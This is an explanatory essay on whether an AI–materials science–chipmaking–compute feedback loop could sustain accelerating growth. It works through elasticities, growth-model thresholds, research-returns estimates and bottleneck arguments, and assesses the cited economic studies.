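# AI, materials science, chipmaking and compute as a feedback loop: how to judge whether it accelerates and what limits it

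## How AI, materials, chips and compute feed one another

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on computer chips, and chipmakers depend on materials that people had to discover, purify and learn to work with. Researchers in materials science, chip design and AI now use AI in their own work. This creates a feedback loop, in which a system's output later becomes one of its inputs. AI helps to find better materials, better materials help to make better chips, and better chips run more AI. People who study the loop disagree about how strong it is, how fast it runs, and whether it could keep speeding up on its own.

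### Once round the loop

A chip is a small piece of silicon with up to billions of tiny switches, wired together to do calculations. A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, thin discs that each hold many chips. Compute is the calculating capacity that chips supply. Training compute is used to produce an AI model, and inference compute is used to run the finished model.

Suppose a chipmaker wants a better metal for the wires inside a chip, one that still carries current well when the wires are only tens of atoms wide. An AI system can go through earlier results and propose alloys to try. AI can also run the tests in a self-driving laboratory, where software chooses each experiment, robots carry it out, and the result guides the next choice. To use the metal, the chipmaker also needs a repeatable process for depositing it on a wafer without damaging what is already there. If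 the process works in a fab, the chips get faster or use less power, or perhaps more of the chips on each wafer work, so the same fab delivers more of them.

AI companies buy the chips and use them to train and run models. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an essay from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, explains that doubling inference compute lets twice as many copies of a model run, while doubling training compute makes the models more capable. Some of those copies can do AI research, and others can go back to looking for alloys, which completes the loop.

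Each step in this chain is a link, in which progress in one field raises progress or output in the next. AI can also improve chip design directly, without going through materials research. The Star's *Silicon Valley wants to build AI that can improve AI* (2026) describes Ricursive Intelligence, a Californian company that two former Google researchers founded to build AI that improves chip designs. Investors have given it US$335 million on the theory that better chips will produce better AI, which will produce better chips.

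### Three loops, and where materials science fits

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a research note from the Oxford-based institute Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops.

In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and all other non-hardware parts of AI. This requires no new chips, so AI benefits from the improvements as soon as a company trains its next model, which takes months. In the chip-technology loop, AI takes over research and design at firms such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures them, and ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the finest patterns on the wafers. Chips improve while the number of factories stays the same. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots make more chips. In the full version of this loop, robots mine the raw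 materials and build and run the factories. A new factory takes years to build.

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, then chip research, then production. Software comes first because AI companies can observe their own researchers and collect training data from them. Much knowledge about chips passes from master to apprentice inside firms that don't build AI, and a hardware researcher often has to run a physical experiment to find out whether an idea was good. Production comes last because it needs capable robots, and robotics has moved slowly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, concentrates on software for much the same reason. A company can put an improved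 AI system back to work on research almost at once, whereas hardware gains have to wait for manufacturing and construction. This focus is sensible, but it leaves a gap around intelligence explosions that run through hardware, which Forethought considers under-analysed.

In an appendix to its essay, Forethought places materials science at the far upstream end of the chip-technology loop. It notes that basic materials science sometimes reaches chips only after very long delays, and judges that chip design and ASML's research drive more of the progress. It gives no measurement to support that ranking.

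Materials science also fits a little awkwardly into the chip-technology loop. Davidson and his co-authors define chip technology as thinking work, which AI could in principle do entirely on a computer, but materials scientists have to heat, coat and examine physical samples. Some of their work also belongs in the production loop, since a new process that rescues faulty chips increases the supply of chips. It is simplest to treat materials science as an early stage of the chip-technology loop that also contributes to production.

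Materials science could matter little for the next few years of chips but a great deal after that. Forethought estimates that chip technology could improve about a hundredfold within the current paradigm, and about a millionfold if engineers approached Landauer's limit, a physical floor on the energy that ordinary computing must use. Both figures are rough, but if they are anywhere near right, most of the possible improvement lies beyond today's way of making chips, and reaching it would probably require new materials.

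Forecasts of AI progress depend on which feedback loop the forecaster thinks matters most. 80,000 Hours describes two camps. One expects AI research on software to produce an explosion of progress within 3 to 12 months once it gets going. The other expects chips and robots to drive most of the progress, which would accelerate gradually over 5 to 20 years.

### Good's argument, and the gap in it

The idea that machines might start a runaway process by improving machines goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In an early version, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine to match a human baby would cost many times more, and one to match the baby Newton only a little more than that. People could then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to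 design "a far more economical and larger machine". He expected science to advance far faster than it ever had, and guessed the date would be 1978.

The famous version came three years later, in Good's (1965) *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design machines better than itself, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) reads Good as implying that the design step repeats, with the first AI building a second, the second building a third, and so on.

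Even if all of that is true, an explosion doesn't "unquestionably" follow. The argument implies a sequence of ever better machines, but not how much better each one is or how long it takes to arrive. If the first machine designs a successor that scores ten points higher on some scale, and each later gain is half the one before, every machine is better than the last but the total gain never reaches twenty points. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the objection in economic terms, arguing that the explosion may not happen if new ideas become harder to find or if the loop runs short of something that AI doesn't supply.

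Good had seen part of the problem. In 1962 he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he considered it "odds on" that it didn't. An editor of the volume added a note in brackets, warning that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good AI would need a very long time to make progress. (The editor's example was psychical research, which has not aged well. The point has.)

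The chip industry is a reason for caution because it has long had a loop of this kind. Chan and colleagues observe that better chips power better tools for designing chips. By 80,000 Hours' figures, the computing power of a chip rose a millionfold between 1971 and 2011. But investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold over the same years, and Cunningham and colleagues count semiconductors among the industries where steady progress has required ever more research effort. Throughout this rapid growth, people kept adding money and researchers from outside the loop. Self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger claim, because it means growth that keeps speeding up with no growth in those outside inputs.

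Loops of that stronger kind may have existed. Davidson et al. give the human population as an example. More people could farm more land and also think of better ways to farm it, which fed more people. Starting from about 200 million in year 0, the population took 1,100 years to double, then 660, then 140, then 60, then 40. That pattern has since broken. 80,000 Hours attributes this to a single link in the loop: population stopped growing in line with economic output, even though output kept growing and people kept inventing better methods.

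People who expect an AI explosion can reasonably reply that older loops still needed people, and nobody could manufacture more of them on demand. Chan and colleagues argue that AI may differ because it could take over more of the work of producing its own successor. This is a good argument about software, but it is weaker when the loop includes a laboratory and a fab, because replacing researchers with AI doesn't make a furnace run faster. Chan and colleagues also concede that even AI systems well beyond human ability might not speed up technology much, because experiments take time and specialised materials need new supply chains.

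### Measuring a link and a loop

To get beyond trading examples, an assessor needs a way to put numbers on links. Economists use elasticity: the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. For an output Y and an input X it is

ε = ∂ log Y / ∂ log X.

If one per cent more experiments yields 0.3 per cent more usable materials, the elasticity of that link is 0.3.

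Elasticities multiply along a chain, so Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of a loop by their product. Suppose a loop has four links, with invented elasticities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5. After one full turn, a one per cent improvement at the start raises the starting point by a further 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08 per cent, which is called the loop gain. One weak link lowers the gain of the whole loop, even if the other links are strong.

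Elasticities also change. A laboratory with plenty of furnaces and few ideas gains a lot from better ideas. Once AI has supplied enough ideas to keep the furnaces running day and night, another good idea adds almost nothing. The furnaces have become the bottleneck, the input or stage whose shortage most limits the whole system's output at a given time. The bottleneck can shift because relieving one usually exposes another.

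None of these quantities includes the loop's turn time, which is the time an improvement takes to travel once round the loop. Ord calls this the generation time and considers it a neglected parameter. He shows that a loop can grow towards infinity in a finite time only if its turns keep getting shorter, approaching zero. That is at least imaginable for software, but the turn time of a loop that includes building a fab is much further from zero.

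### Two ways in which one solution helps another

Solving a problem in one field can give the next field a better tool, so the same effort there achieves more. A new alloy lets a chip designer draw thinner wires, a faster chip lets an AI researcher run more calculations for the same money, and a better model gives a materials scientist better guesses about what to try.

An advance can also make the next constraint far more worthwhile to relieve without making it any easier to relieve. In an example from 80,000 Hours, a chip costs about $2 an hour to run, and software improves until the chip can do the work of a human office worker. It might then earn $20 an hour, or even $200. Investors who once put hundreds of billions of dollars into chip production would now have reason to put in trillions, even though the better software has not built any factories or shortened the queue for ASML's machines.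 The same can happen in a laboratory whose one furnace makes ten samples a week. If the number of decent ideas rises from eight a week to a hundred, a second furnace goes from a waste of money to an obvious purchase.

A better tool raises the output of the next link directly, while a higher payoff raises that link's elasticity with respect to whatever is scarce. But a higher payoff does nothing until somebody acts on it. Someone has to borrow the money, order the furnace, train the technician and wait for delivery, and the effect can stop at any of those stages. A soaring price for chips therefore shows that more fabs would be valuable without showing that any will be built.

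*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) uses a formal growth model to make a related distinction between a technological loop, in which research in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive, and an economic loop, in which higher output finances further research. The economic loop is one way a higher payoff leads to action, provided the money can buy whatever is in short supply.

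### What an assessor has to find out

The first question is whether the loop gain is large enough, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find, for the loop to keep accelerating without outside help. If it isn't, AI may still bring a large and valuable improvement in chips, but that is a forecast of a one-off gain rather than of self-sustaining acceleration.

Labour, capital or physical throughput could limit the loop. Physical throughput is the number of experiments, wafers, machines or megawatts that existing equipment can deliver in a given time. Any extrapolation has to start by identifying the current limit, because a loop gain measured today holds only until the loop reaches its next bottleneck.

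Each link in the loop needs its own evidence, because a striking laboratory result is not evidence about the fab, the power supply or the AI company's research budget.

The time each turn takes also matters, because two loops with the same gain can have very different consequences if one takes a few months per turn and the other takes ten years.

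## Calculating whether the loop sustains itself

The loop keeps speeding up only if better chips and software help research more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it. Davidson and colleagues derived a condition for this in a growth model they released through the US National Bureau of Economic Research in 2026. The condition is easiest to follow if we start with a single technology and then add the others.

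### One technology, then two

Let S stand for the level of AI software, and suppose it improves at the rate

dS/dt = S^(1−β).

Dividing both sides by S gives the percentage growth rate, S^(−β). Everything now depends on the sign of β, the measure of diminishing returns.

If β is positive, the growth rate falls as the software improves. With β = 1, the software gains the same amount every year, so its level goes 1, 2, 3, 4 while its yearly growth falls from 100 per cent to 50 to 33. If β is zero, the growth rate never changes, which is ordinary exponential growth. If β is negative, the growth rate rises as the software improves. With β = −1 and a starting level of 1, the level doubles in six months, doubles again in three, again in about six weeks, and reaches infinity at the end of the year. Economists call this explosive growth. No real technology reaches infinity, so something the equation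 leaves out must eventually stop the acceleration.

Economists' estimates of β are nearly always positive, so a single technology working alone would slow down. Two technologies can do better if each helps the other. Let H be the level of computing hardware, and write

dS/dt = S^(1−βS) × H^φS

dH/dt = H^(1−βH) × S^φH.

Here φS is the strength with which better hardware helps software research, and φH is the strength with which better software helps hardware research. Growth explodes when

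φS × φH > βS × βH.

We can see why by following a one per cent improvement in hardware round the loop. It makes software research φS per cent faster, but the extra progress uses up ideas and makes further progress harder. This added difficulty cancels the speedup once software is φS/βS per cent higher than it otherwise would be. In the same way, each extra one per cent of software leaves hardware φH/βH per cent higher. The loop gain is the product of the two ratios, and it is above one exactly when the inequality holds.

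With βS = 1 and βH = 0.2, the product βS × βH is 0.2. If both spillovers are 0.4, their product is 0.16, which is below 0.2, so the loop fails the test. A 1 per cent improvement in hardware improves software by 0.4 per cent, which then improves hardware by 0.8 per cent, so the gains shrink with each turn of the loop. If both spillovers are 0.5, their product is 0.25, which is above 0.2, so the loop passes and a 1 per cent improvement in hardware leads to a further improvement of 1.25 per cent.

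The failing and passing cases would look much the same for a very long time. If both start with hardware improving at 35 per cent a year and software growing in balance with it, the equations imply that hardware's growth rate takes 100 years to halve in the failing case and about 43 years to double in the passing case. By those dates hardware would be at least a billion times better in either case, far beyond the millionfold improvement that Forethought thinks possible near Landauer's limit. So a loop that only just passes would hit a physical ceiling long before anyone noticed it accelerating. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, also concedes that output may take many decades to run away when the loop is close to the threshold.

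### Adding up several loops

The real economy has more than two feedback loops, and they overlap. Cunningham and colleagues' rule for combining them is to multiply the elasticities along each loop, as in the chain of four links in the last section, and then add the products.

In the baseline model, algorithmic efficiency grows as developers need less training compute to reach a given level of ability. This growth feeds back on itself in two ways. First, the existing stock of algorithms directly makes the next discovery easier or harder, an effect with strength 1 − β. Second, better algorithms produce more capable AI models, which help to find better algorithms. If the two strengths add up to more than one, growth accelerates without outside help. If they add up to exactly one, growth is exponential, and if they add up to less than one, it dies out.

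Suppose β is 0.6, so the direct route has a strength of 0.4. Suppose also that a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises capability by 0.8 per cent, and that a 1 per cent increase in capability speeds up discovery by 0.5 per cent. The route through capability then has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The total is 0.8, so growth gradually dies out.

AI can also improve through an economic loop, in which its revenue pays for more chips to train more capable AI. This loop can run even if nobody discovers a better algorithm. For example, if one per cent more capability raises revenue by 0.8 per cent, the stock of chips grows in proportion to revenue, and one per cent more training compute raises capability by 0.5 per cent, then each one per cent gain in capability leads to a further gain of 0.8 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.4 per cent through this loop.

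Before adding this to the research loop, both have to be in the same units, meaning the lasting gain from one turn. Dividing the research loop's 0.4 by its β of 0.6 gives 0.67. The sum is 0.67 + 0.4 = 1.07, so the two loops together sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. (This still leaves out a further loop in Cunningham and colleagues' model, in which revenue also pays for the compute that researchers use for experiments and for running AI researchers.)

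The strength of that economic loop depends heavily on the 1 in the middle. Cunningham and colleagues assume that chips and data accumulate one for one with output, where output can mean either a whole economy or the revenue of one AI company. The assumption is reasonable for one company. If its revenue doubles, it can outbid others and buy twice as many chips at roughly the going price. All AI companies together can't do this unless fabs make more chips. An elasticity taken from one company's accounts will therefore overstate the economic loop for the industry.

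Their rule also helps identify which kinds of AI progress matter for a given loop. They separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capabilities feed back into better algorithms, so AI research could accelerate while the rest of the world changed little. A loop that runs through a materials laboratory and a fab demands more, because AI has to be good at whatever slows work there. Narrow progress might still meet some of those demands. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that if AI accelerates only on tasks whose results are easy to check, it could bring breakthroughs in computational chemistry and new materials while progress in messier fields remains slow.

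### The condition with numbers in it

The full model in Davidson and colleagues divides work into four sectors, and in each of them AI performs some fraction f of the tasks, the automation share. The amount of AI labour depends on how many chips there are, how good they are, and how good the software is. One per cent more of any of these gives one per cent more AI labour. With historical estimates filled in, growth is explosive when

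fS + 5fH + 0.53fA + fY > 1.

| Share | Tasks that it covers | Weight | Origin of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| fS | Research on AI software | 1 | β of 1 |
| fH | Research on computing hardware | 5 | β of 0.2 |
| fA | Research that raises productivity in the rest of the economy | 0.53 | β of 3.1, with an allowance for reinvestment |
| fY | Production of goods and services | 1 | Extra output buys chips in proportion |

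Each term represents one loop and follows the multiplying rule. In hardware research, if AI performs a fraction fH of the tasks, one per cent more AI labour adds fH per cent to the research effort. With a β of 0.2, one per cent more effort eventually yields 1/0.2 = 5 per cent better hardware. Better hardware means more AI labour, so the loop produces a further 5fH per cent of AI labour. The same reasoning gives software, with a β of 1, a weight of 1/1 = 1.

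The other two terms are economic loops. In the first, AI performs a fraction fY of the tasks in production. One per cent more AI labour raises output by fY per cent once firms have added ordinary machines and buildings to match, and the extra output pays for fY per cent more chips. The second loop runs through research in the rest of the economy, where one per cent more effort raises productivity by only 1/3.1 = 0.32 per cent. Higher productivity also lets firms buy more machines, which raise output again. Dividing by labour's share of national income (about 0.6) accounts for this and brings the weight to roughly 0.53.

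The left side of the condition is therefore the total further percentage increase in AI labour that results from an initial one per cent increase. If it is more than one, the loop sustains itself.

If AI is used only in hardware research, it has to perform 20 per cent of the tasks for the loop to sustain itself. If it performs equal shares of software and hardware research, 17 per cent is enough, and if it performs equal shares in all four sectors, 13 per cent is enough. If it is used only in software research, it has to perform about 100 per cent, so even complete automation would only bring growth to the borderline.

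A lopsided case is more realistic, since AI companies have automated their own work first. Let AI perform half of software research and 5 per cent of the tasks everywhere else:

0.5 + 5 × 0.05 + 0.53 × 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.83.

This is below one, so growth isn't explosive. Now raise AI's share of hardware research from 5 to 10 per cent and leave the rest alone:

0.5 + 5 × 0.10 + 0.53 × 0.05 + 0.05 = 1.08.

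Five percentage points of chip research have moved the whole economy across the threshold, so it is important to know where the 5 comes from.

A loop that cannot sustain itself still amplifies improvements from outside. If each turn returns 83 per cent of what went in, a one per cent improvement grows to 1 + 0.83 + 0.83² and so on, or nearly 6 per cent. If each turn returned 50 per cent, the improvement would only double. The amplification rises steeply as the return approaches 100 per cent, which helps to explain another result from Davidson and colleagues, that automating 8 per cent of tasks across the economy is enough to double its long-run growth, while explosive growth requires automating 13 per cent.

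### How economists measured the returns to chip research

The weight on hardware is based on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compared research effort with results in several industries. For chips, the paper used Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors (tiny switches) on a chip doubles about every two years.

An earlier working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), sets out the calculation in detail. For output, they use a doubling every two years, or growth of 35 per cent a year, which they treat as constant since 1971. For input, they added up the research spending of 30 chip firms and 11 makers of chipmaking equipment, using patent records to estimate how much of a conglomerate's research concerned chips. They then divided the spending by the average income of men with a university degree to get the number of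 researchers the money could have hired, which they call "effective scientists". That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 6.8 per cent a year.

To get from these figures to β, they assume that the growth rate of a technology A depends on research effort R and on how far the technology has already come:

growth of A = α × R × A^(−β).

Because α is constant and growth in chips held steady while R rose by 6.8 per cent a year, A^(−β) must have fallen by 6.8 per cent a year. A grew by 35 per cent a year, so β is 6.8/35, or about 0.2.

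The last section treated the chip industry's rising research spending as a reason for caution, but the same rise gives chip research the largest weight in the model. These are consistent because an 18-fold rise in effort produced a roughly three-million-fold rise in transistors per chip. Chip ideas have quickly become harder to find because the industry has put so much effort into finding them. For a given amount of progress, though, the difficulty rises more slowly in chips than in any other case Bloom and colleagues studied, apart from one measure of cotton yields on which research got easier. They estimate a β of 3.4 for the US economy as a whole (Davidson and colleagues use 3.1, from the 2020 version) and 4.5 or 7.2 for corn yields, depending on which research they count.

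We can check the 0.2 against other estimates, because Bloom and colleagues repeated the calculation with other ways of counting research spending. The following results apply those estimates to the growth condition, with the other three weights unchanged.

| Research spending counted | Yearly fall in research productivity | β | Weight on fH | Threshold, hardware research alone | Threshold, all four sectors |
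|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6.8% | 0.19 | 5.1 | 19% | 13% |
| Narrow: each firm's research scaled by its share of chip patents | 4.8% | 0.14 | 7.3 | 14% | 10% |
| Broad: all research at specialist chip firms, conglomerates marked down | 7.6% | 0.22 | 4.6 | 22% | 14% |
| Intel only, narrow measure | 13.6% | 0.39 | 2.6 | 39% | 20% |

The Intel row is a poor guide to the industry because Intel accounted for only 0.4 per cent of chip research spending in 1971. Its later growth mostly reflects a small company becoming a very large one. Without that row, the weight on hardware is between 4.6 and 7.3, a fairly narrow range for this sort of estimate.

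But all these rows assume that output grew at a constant 35 per cent a year, and all use data that end in 2014. Bloom and colleagues knew of claims that Moore's law was slowing. They reasonably kept the constant rate because any slowdown would only strengthen their finding that ideas are getting harder to find. However, a slowdown would also raise β and lower the weight on hardware, so the constant rate is not a cautious assumption for someone using their β to forecast an explosion.

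AI companies need calculations per dollar and per watt, not transistors as such. If one per cent more transistors yields only half a per cent more useful calculation, the weight on hardware falls from 5 to 2.5. The weight could also rise, since a chip designed specially for AI can do more useful calculation with the same number of transistors.

Help from other fields also complicates the calculation, and this matters a lot for materials science. Bloom and colleagues mention that work in another branch of materials science might produce an idea that improves chips. They argue that this doesn't undermine their finding that chip research has become less productive, because outside help would make it look more productive over time. That is right for their question, but it is a problem for the loop, because their method credits chip researchers with improvements that came from other fields. If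 materials scientists elsewhere supplied part of the progress, then 1 per cent more chip research alone would have improved chips by less than 5 per cent.

Past returns may also not continue if AI adds research labour much faster than the chip industry ever did. The industry took about ten years to double its research effort. Bloom and colleagues note that doubling research within a single year could lead to duplicated work, a problem that gradual expansion would ease. β can change over time too. In Bloom and colleagues' results for cancer, research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, and less productive after that. Chips may not keep a β of 0.2 as engineers approach physical limits, where further improvement must become harder.

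### Whether chip research is the strongest lever

Taken at face value, the condition implies that automating hardware research has by far the largest effect. In the lopsided example, the total fell 0.17 short of one. Closing that gap would take any one of these increases in automation: about 3.5 percentage points in hardware research, 17 points in software research, 17 points in production, or 33 points in research elsewhere in the economy. Davidson and colleagues write in their column that automating a hardware research task has about ten times the effect of automating a task in producing final goods, but their own condition gives five times. Ten is close to the ratio between hardware research and research in the rest of the economy (5/0.53 = 9.4), so they may have mixed up the two comparisons.

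Even with the Intel-only weight of 2.6, automating one more percentage point of hardware research has a larger effect than automating a point anywhere else, so the ranking holds. But AI's effect in each area also depends on how much of the research it can automate, so hardware is not necessarily where AI will have the most effect. Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, so going from 50 to 67 per cent of software research might be easier than going from 5 to 8.5 per cent of hardware research. The model doesn't estimate which is easier.

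The 5 has a more basic problem. In the growth model, research effort consists only of human and AI labour, not laboratory equipment or test wafers. But the 5 comes from historical data in which Bloom and colleagues measured total research spending, including machines and materials, and converted all of it into an equivalent number of scientists. That is a sensible way to test whether ideas are getting harder to find, but it means that a one per cent rise in "effective scientists" was a one per cent rise in the whole budget. Using the 5 in the growth model therefore attributes the entire return to labour.

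A rule that Cunningham and colleagues use for AI research shows how large the error could be. When a firm minimises the cost of its research, the elasticity of research effort with respect to each input equals that input's share of the budget. Suppose wages make up half of a chip firm's research budget (an invented figure). One per cent more labour, with the same equipment, then adds only half a per cent to research effort. The weight on hardware drops from 5 to 2.5, so automating hardware research alone would cross the threshold only at 40 per cent automation. The lopsided example falls from 1.08 to 0.83, back below the threshold.

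If a growing economy also pays for more equipment, that recovers part of the loss. The explosion can then go no faster than laboratories and toolmakers deliver the equipment.

The condition has no term for materials science. Work that chip firms do on new metals and insulators belongs in hardware research, with a weight of 5, while basic research at a university belongs with the rest of the economy, with a weight of 0.53. The same experiment could therefore count almost ten times as much at a chip firm as at a university. Materials research also relies heavily on equipment, so an estimate that treats research as labour is least trustworthy for this part of the loop.

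### What the model's authors concede

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They present their result as a claim about what is possible, and list physical constraints on building compute among the factors that will determine whether it happens and how fast. They also say the 13 per cent threshold "may seem surprisingly low" and depends on simplifying assumptions, above all a formula in which plentiful AI labour can always make up for scarce human labour.

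Without that formula, automated tasks become abundant while human tasks limit progress, so each additional AI worker adds less than the last. The paper calls this endogenous dampening and describes it as an important feature of the economics of AI, but its simulation of a six-year path to a singularity leaves it out. The paper suggests that AI might take over new tasks quickly enough to offset the dampening. That is possible, but an automation share of 13 per cent then can't show on its own that the loop sustains itself, because the share has to keep rising fast enough.

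The column is too optimistic in describing the labour share, the returns to research and the automation share as "all observable". The labour share is in the national accounts, and Bloom and colleagues show what it takes to estimate returns. The automation share is much harder to measure because tasks differ in how much they contribute to a result, so counting jobs or lines of code is not enough. For example, an AI system that drafts most of a laboratory's reports has not automated most of the laboratory's research.

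Even for AI companies, which should be the easiest case, Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers, and they had to treat the effect of better AI on research effort as an unknown. They roughly estimate that AI research does not currently sustain its own acceleration, though the loop seems to be strengthening. Applying the growth condition to chips requires a figure for fH. With a weight of 5, overestimating that share by four percentage points adds 0.2 to the total.

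## Finding the input that limits the loop

The growth condition includes only labour as an input to research, so it overstates the loop gain wherever a furnace, a wafer line or a year-long test limits how fast research can go. An assessor can look for such limits in steps that must be done in sequence, inputs that can't replace one another, and research that can't usefully be done in parallel.

### Steps that have to wait for one another

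Suppose a chipmaker needs 36 months to bring a new wiring metal into its chips. All the figures here are invented.

| Stage | Months now | With AI in the first two stages | With faster wafer runs as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Synthesis and measurement | 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Wafer runs | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Reliability tests | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 36 | 25.2 | 17.2 |

AI makes the first two stages ten times faster, but the programme as a whole gets only 36/25.2 = 1.43 times faster. Even if design and synthesis took no time at all, the figure would be 1.5. This is Amdahl's law, one of the results on which *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) builds its account of AI-assisted work. If a fix applies to a share p of the total time and makes that share k times faster, the whole job gets faster by

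1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

AI in the laboratory makes faster wafer runs more valuable. Suppose the fab does wafer runs three times faster. Without AI in the laboratory, the programme becomes 1.29 times faster (36 months become 28). With AI already there, it becomes 1.47 times faster (25.2 months become 17.2). The fab saves eight months either way, but eight months is a larger share of the shorter programme. If each new metal builds on the last, the faster wafer runs add about one extra generation per decade in the first case and more than two in the second.

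A company can pursue many advances at once, but serial time limits how soon one can build on another. A rich chipmaker could run ten of these programmes side by side and finish ten metals every three years. None of the ten would be ready in time to help design the others.

A faster stage can also raise the loop gain without changing the turn time. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites Gustafson's law as the counterpoint to Amdahl's, because people often use extra speed to take on a bigger problem instead of finishing the old one sooner. The laboratory could keep its six months for design, try ten times as many alloys and send a better one to the fab.

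Choosing better metals can also save time if programmes sometimes fail. Say half of all metals fail the final reliability test, and each failure sends the team back to the beginning. A success then takes 72 months on average. If AI picks metals well enough that three quarters pass, the average falls to 48 months, even though no stage is faster. The tenfold speed-up of design and synthesis saves less, lowering the average only to 50.4 months. An assessor who times only the AI's own stage would miss the gain from better choices.

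Some serial delays come from institutions and training rather than physics. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists ethics and safety approvals, legal agreements over data and materials, recruitment, visas, peer review and the years it takes to train an independent scientist. Much of the list concerns biology (alloy research doesn't need ethics approval, for example), but a materials laboratory also has to hire and train people.

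Finding a slow step doesn't show how much it limits the loop. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, rightly complain that many arguments against very fast growth point to a bottleneck without saying how much growth it would still allow. In the invented programme, even if nobody could ever shorten the reliability tests, the whole programme could still become three times faster. That would be a very large improvement for a chipmaker, but the fixed tests would rule out a loop whose turns keep getting shorter.

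### When one input can replace another

No amount of clever design can stand in for a reliability test. In other cases, though, thinking can replace equipment, as when a chemist who plans more carefully needs fewer experiments. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. They often use a production function in which σ stays constant:

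F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

F is research effort, K is equipment, L is thinking work and γ is the weight on equipment. The formula is easier to understand from its results. Give the two inputs equal weight, hold equipment fixed and add thinking work:

| σ | Twice the thinking | Ten times | A hundred times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 30 | No ceiling |
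| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When σ is above one, the inputs are substitutes, and enough thinking can make up for a shortage of equipment. When σ is exactly one, more thinking always helps, but doubling it less than doubles research effort. When σ is below one, the inputs are complements, and more thinking can raise research effort only up to a limit set by the amount of equipment. When σ is zero, the two inputs have to grow together.

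The 36-month programme follows the same formula, with σ = 0.5. The two inputs are the speed of the first two stages and the speed of the last two, each weighted by the share of time that pair takes.

The first three rows barely differ when thinking work doubles, but they differ enormously when it rises a hundredfold. Research budgets have mostly changed gradually, so it is hard to tell the rows apart using past data. Forecasts of an AI explosion, however, concern the large increases on the right-hand side of the table.

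A loop gain can shrink quickly for the same reason. In the last section, a chip firm that spent half its research budget on wages had a weight of 2.5 on hardware research. If σ is 0.5 and AI multiplies the firm's research labour by ten without adding equipment, the next one per cent of labour adds only 0.09 per cent to research effort, so the weight falls to about 0.45.

The choice of σ therefore has a large effect on a forecast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets σ at one in a footnote and gives thinking work a weight of 0.7, because about 70 per cent of research spending in US data goes on labour. A hundredfold rise in thinking then yields 25 times as much research effort. With the same weights and σ at 0.5, it yields 3.3 times as much. The spending share is a sensible guide to the effect of adding one per cent more labour, but not to the effect of a hundredfold increase.

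Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones developed the best-known version of the weak-link argument. By Erdil and Besiroglu's summary, the three economists treat AI as the latest form of automation and show that automating research can raise growth, or even produce a singularity, under certain conditions. But tasks that are essential and hard to improve can hold growth back even when AI does nearly everything else, which economists call a Baumol effect. Suppose a laboratory spends half its budget on analysis and half on furnace time, and AI cuts the cost of analysis by 99 per cent. Furnace time then makes up 99 per cent of the smaller bill, so making analysis free would save only another one per cent.

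*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) later applied this reasoning to separate research fields. In its model, AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks. In the table above, a tenfold gain in thinking makes research 4.3 times faster in a field where σ is 2 and 1.8 times faster where it is 0.5. An impressive result in software research is therefore weak evidence of how much AI will speed up materials research, even if the AI is equally good at both.

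Chipmaking seems to have strong bottlenecks. According to *Innovation Complexity Tradeoff* (2025), small errors can make a complex product useless, and semiconductor firms clone their successful factories in case some seemingly incidental choice is essential. If a chip needs 1,000 steps and each works 99.9 per cent of the time, about 37 per cent of the chips come out right. If AI perfects 500 of those steps, the figure rises to 61 per cent, and it can rise further only if the other 500 improve.

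### An attempt to measure substitution

Whitfill and Wu (*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, 2025) tried to estimate σ for AI companies, where researchers do the thinking work and the equipment is the compute they use for experiments. The paper covers OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and China's DeepSeek in various years from 2014 to 2024. The method assumes that a firm minimising its costs will shift towards whichever input becomes relatively cheaper. If wages double relative to the price of compute, and the firm responds by using twice as much compute per employee, σ is one. If it uses more than that, σ is higher.

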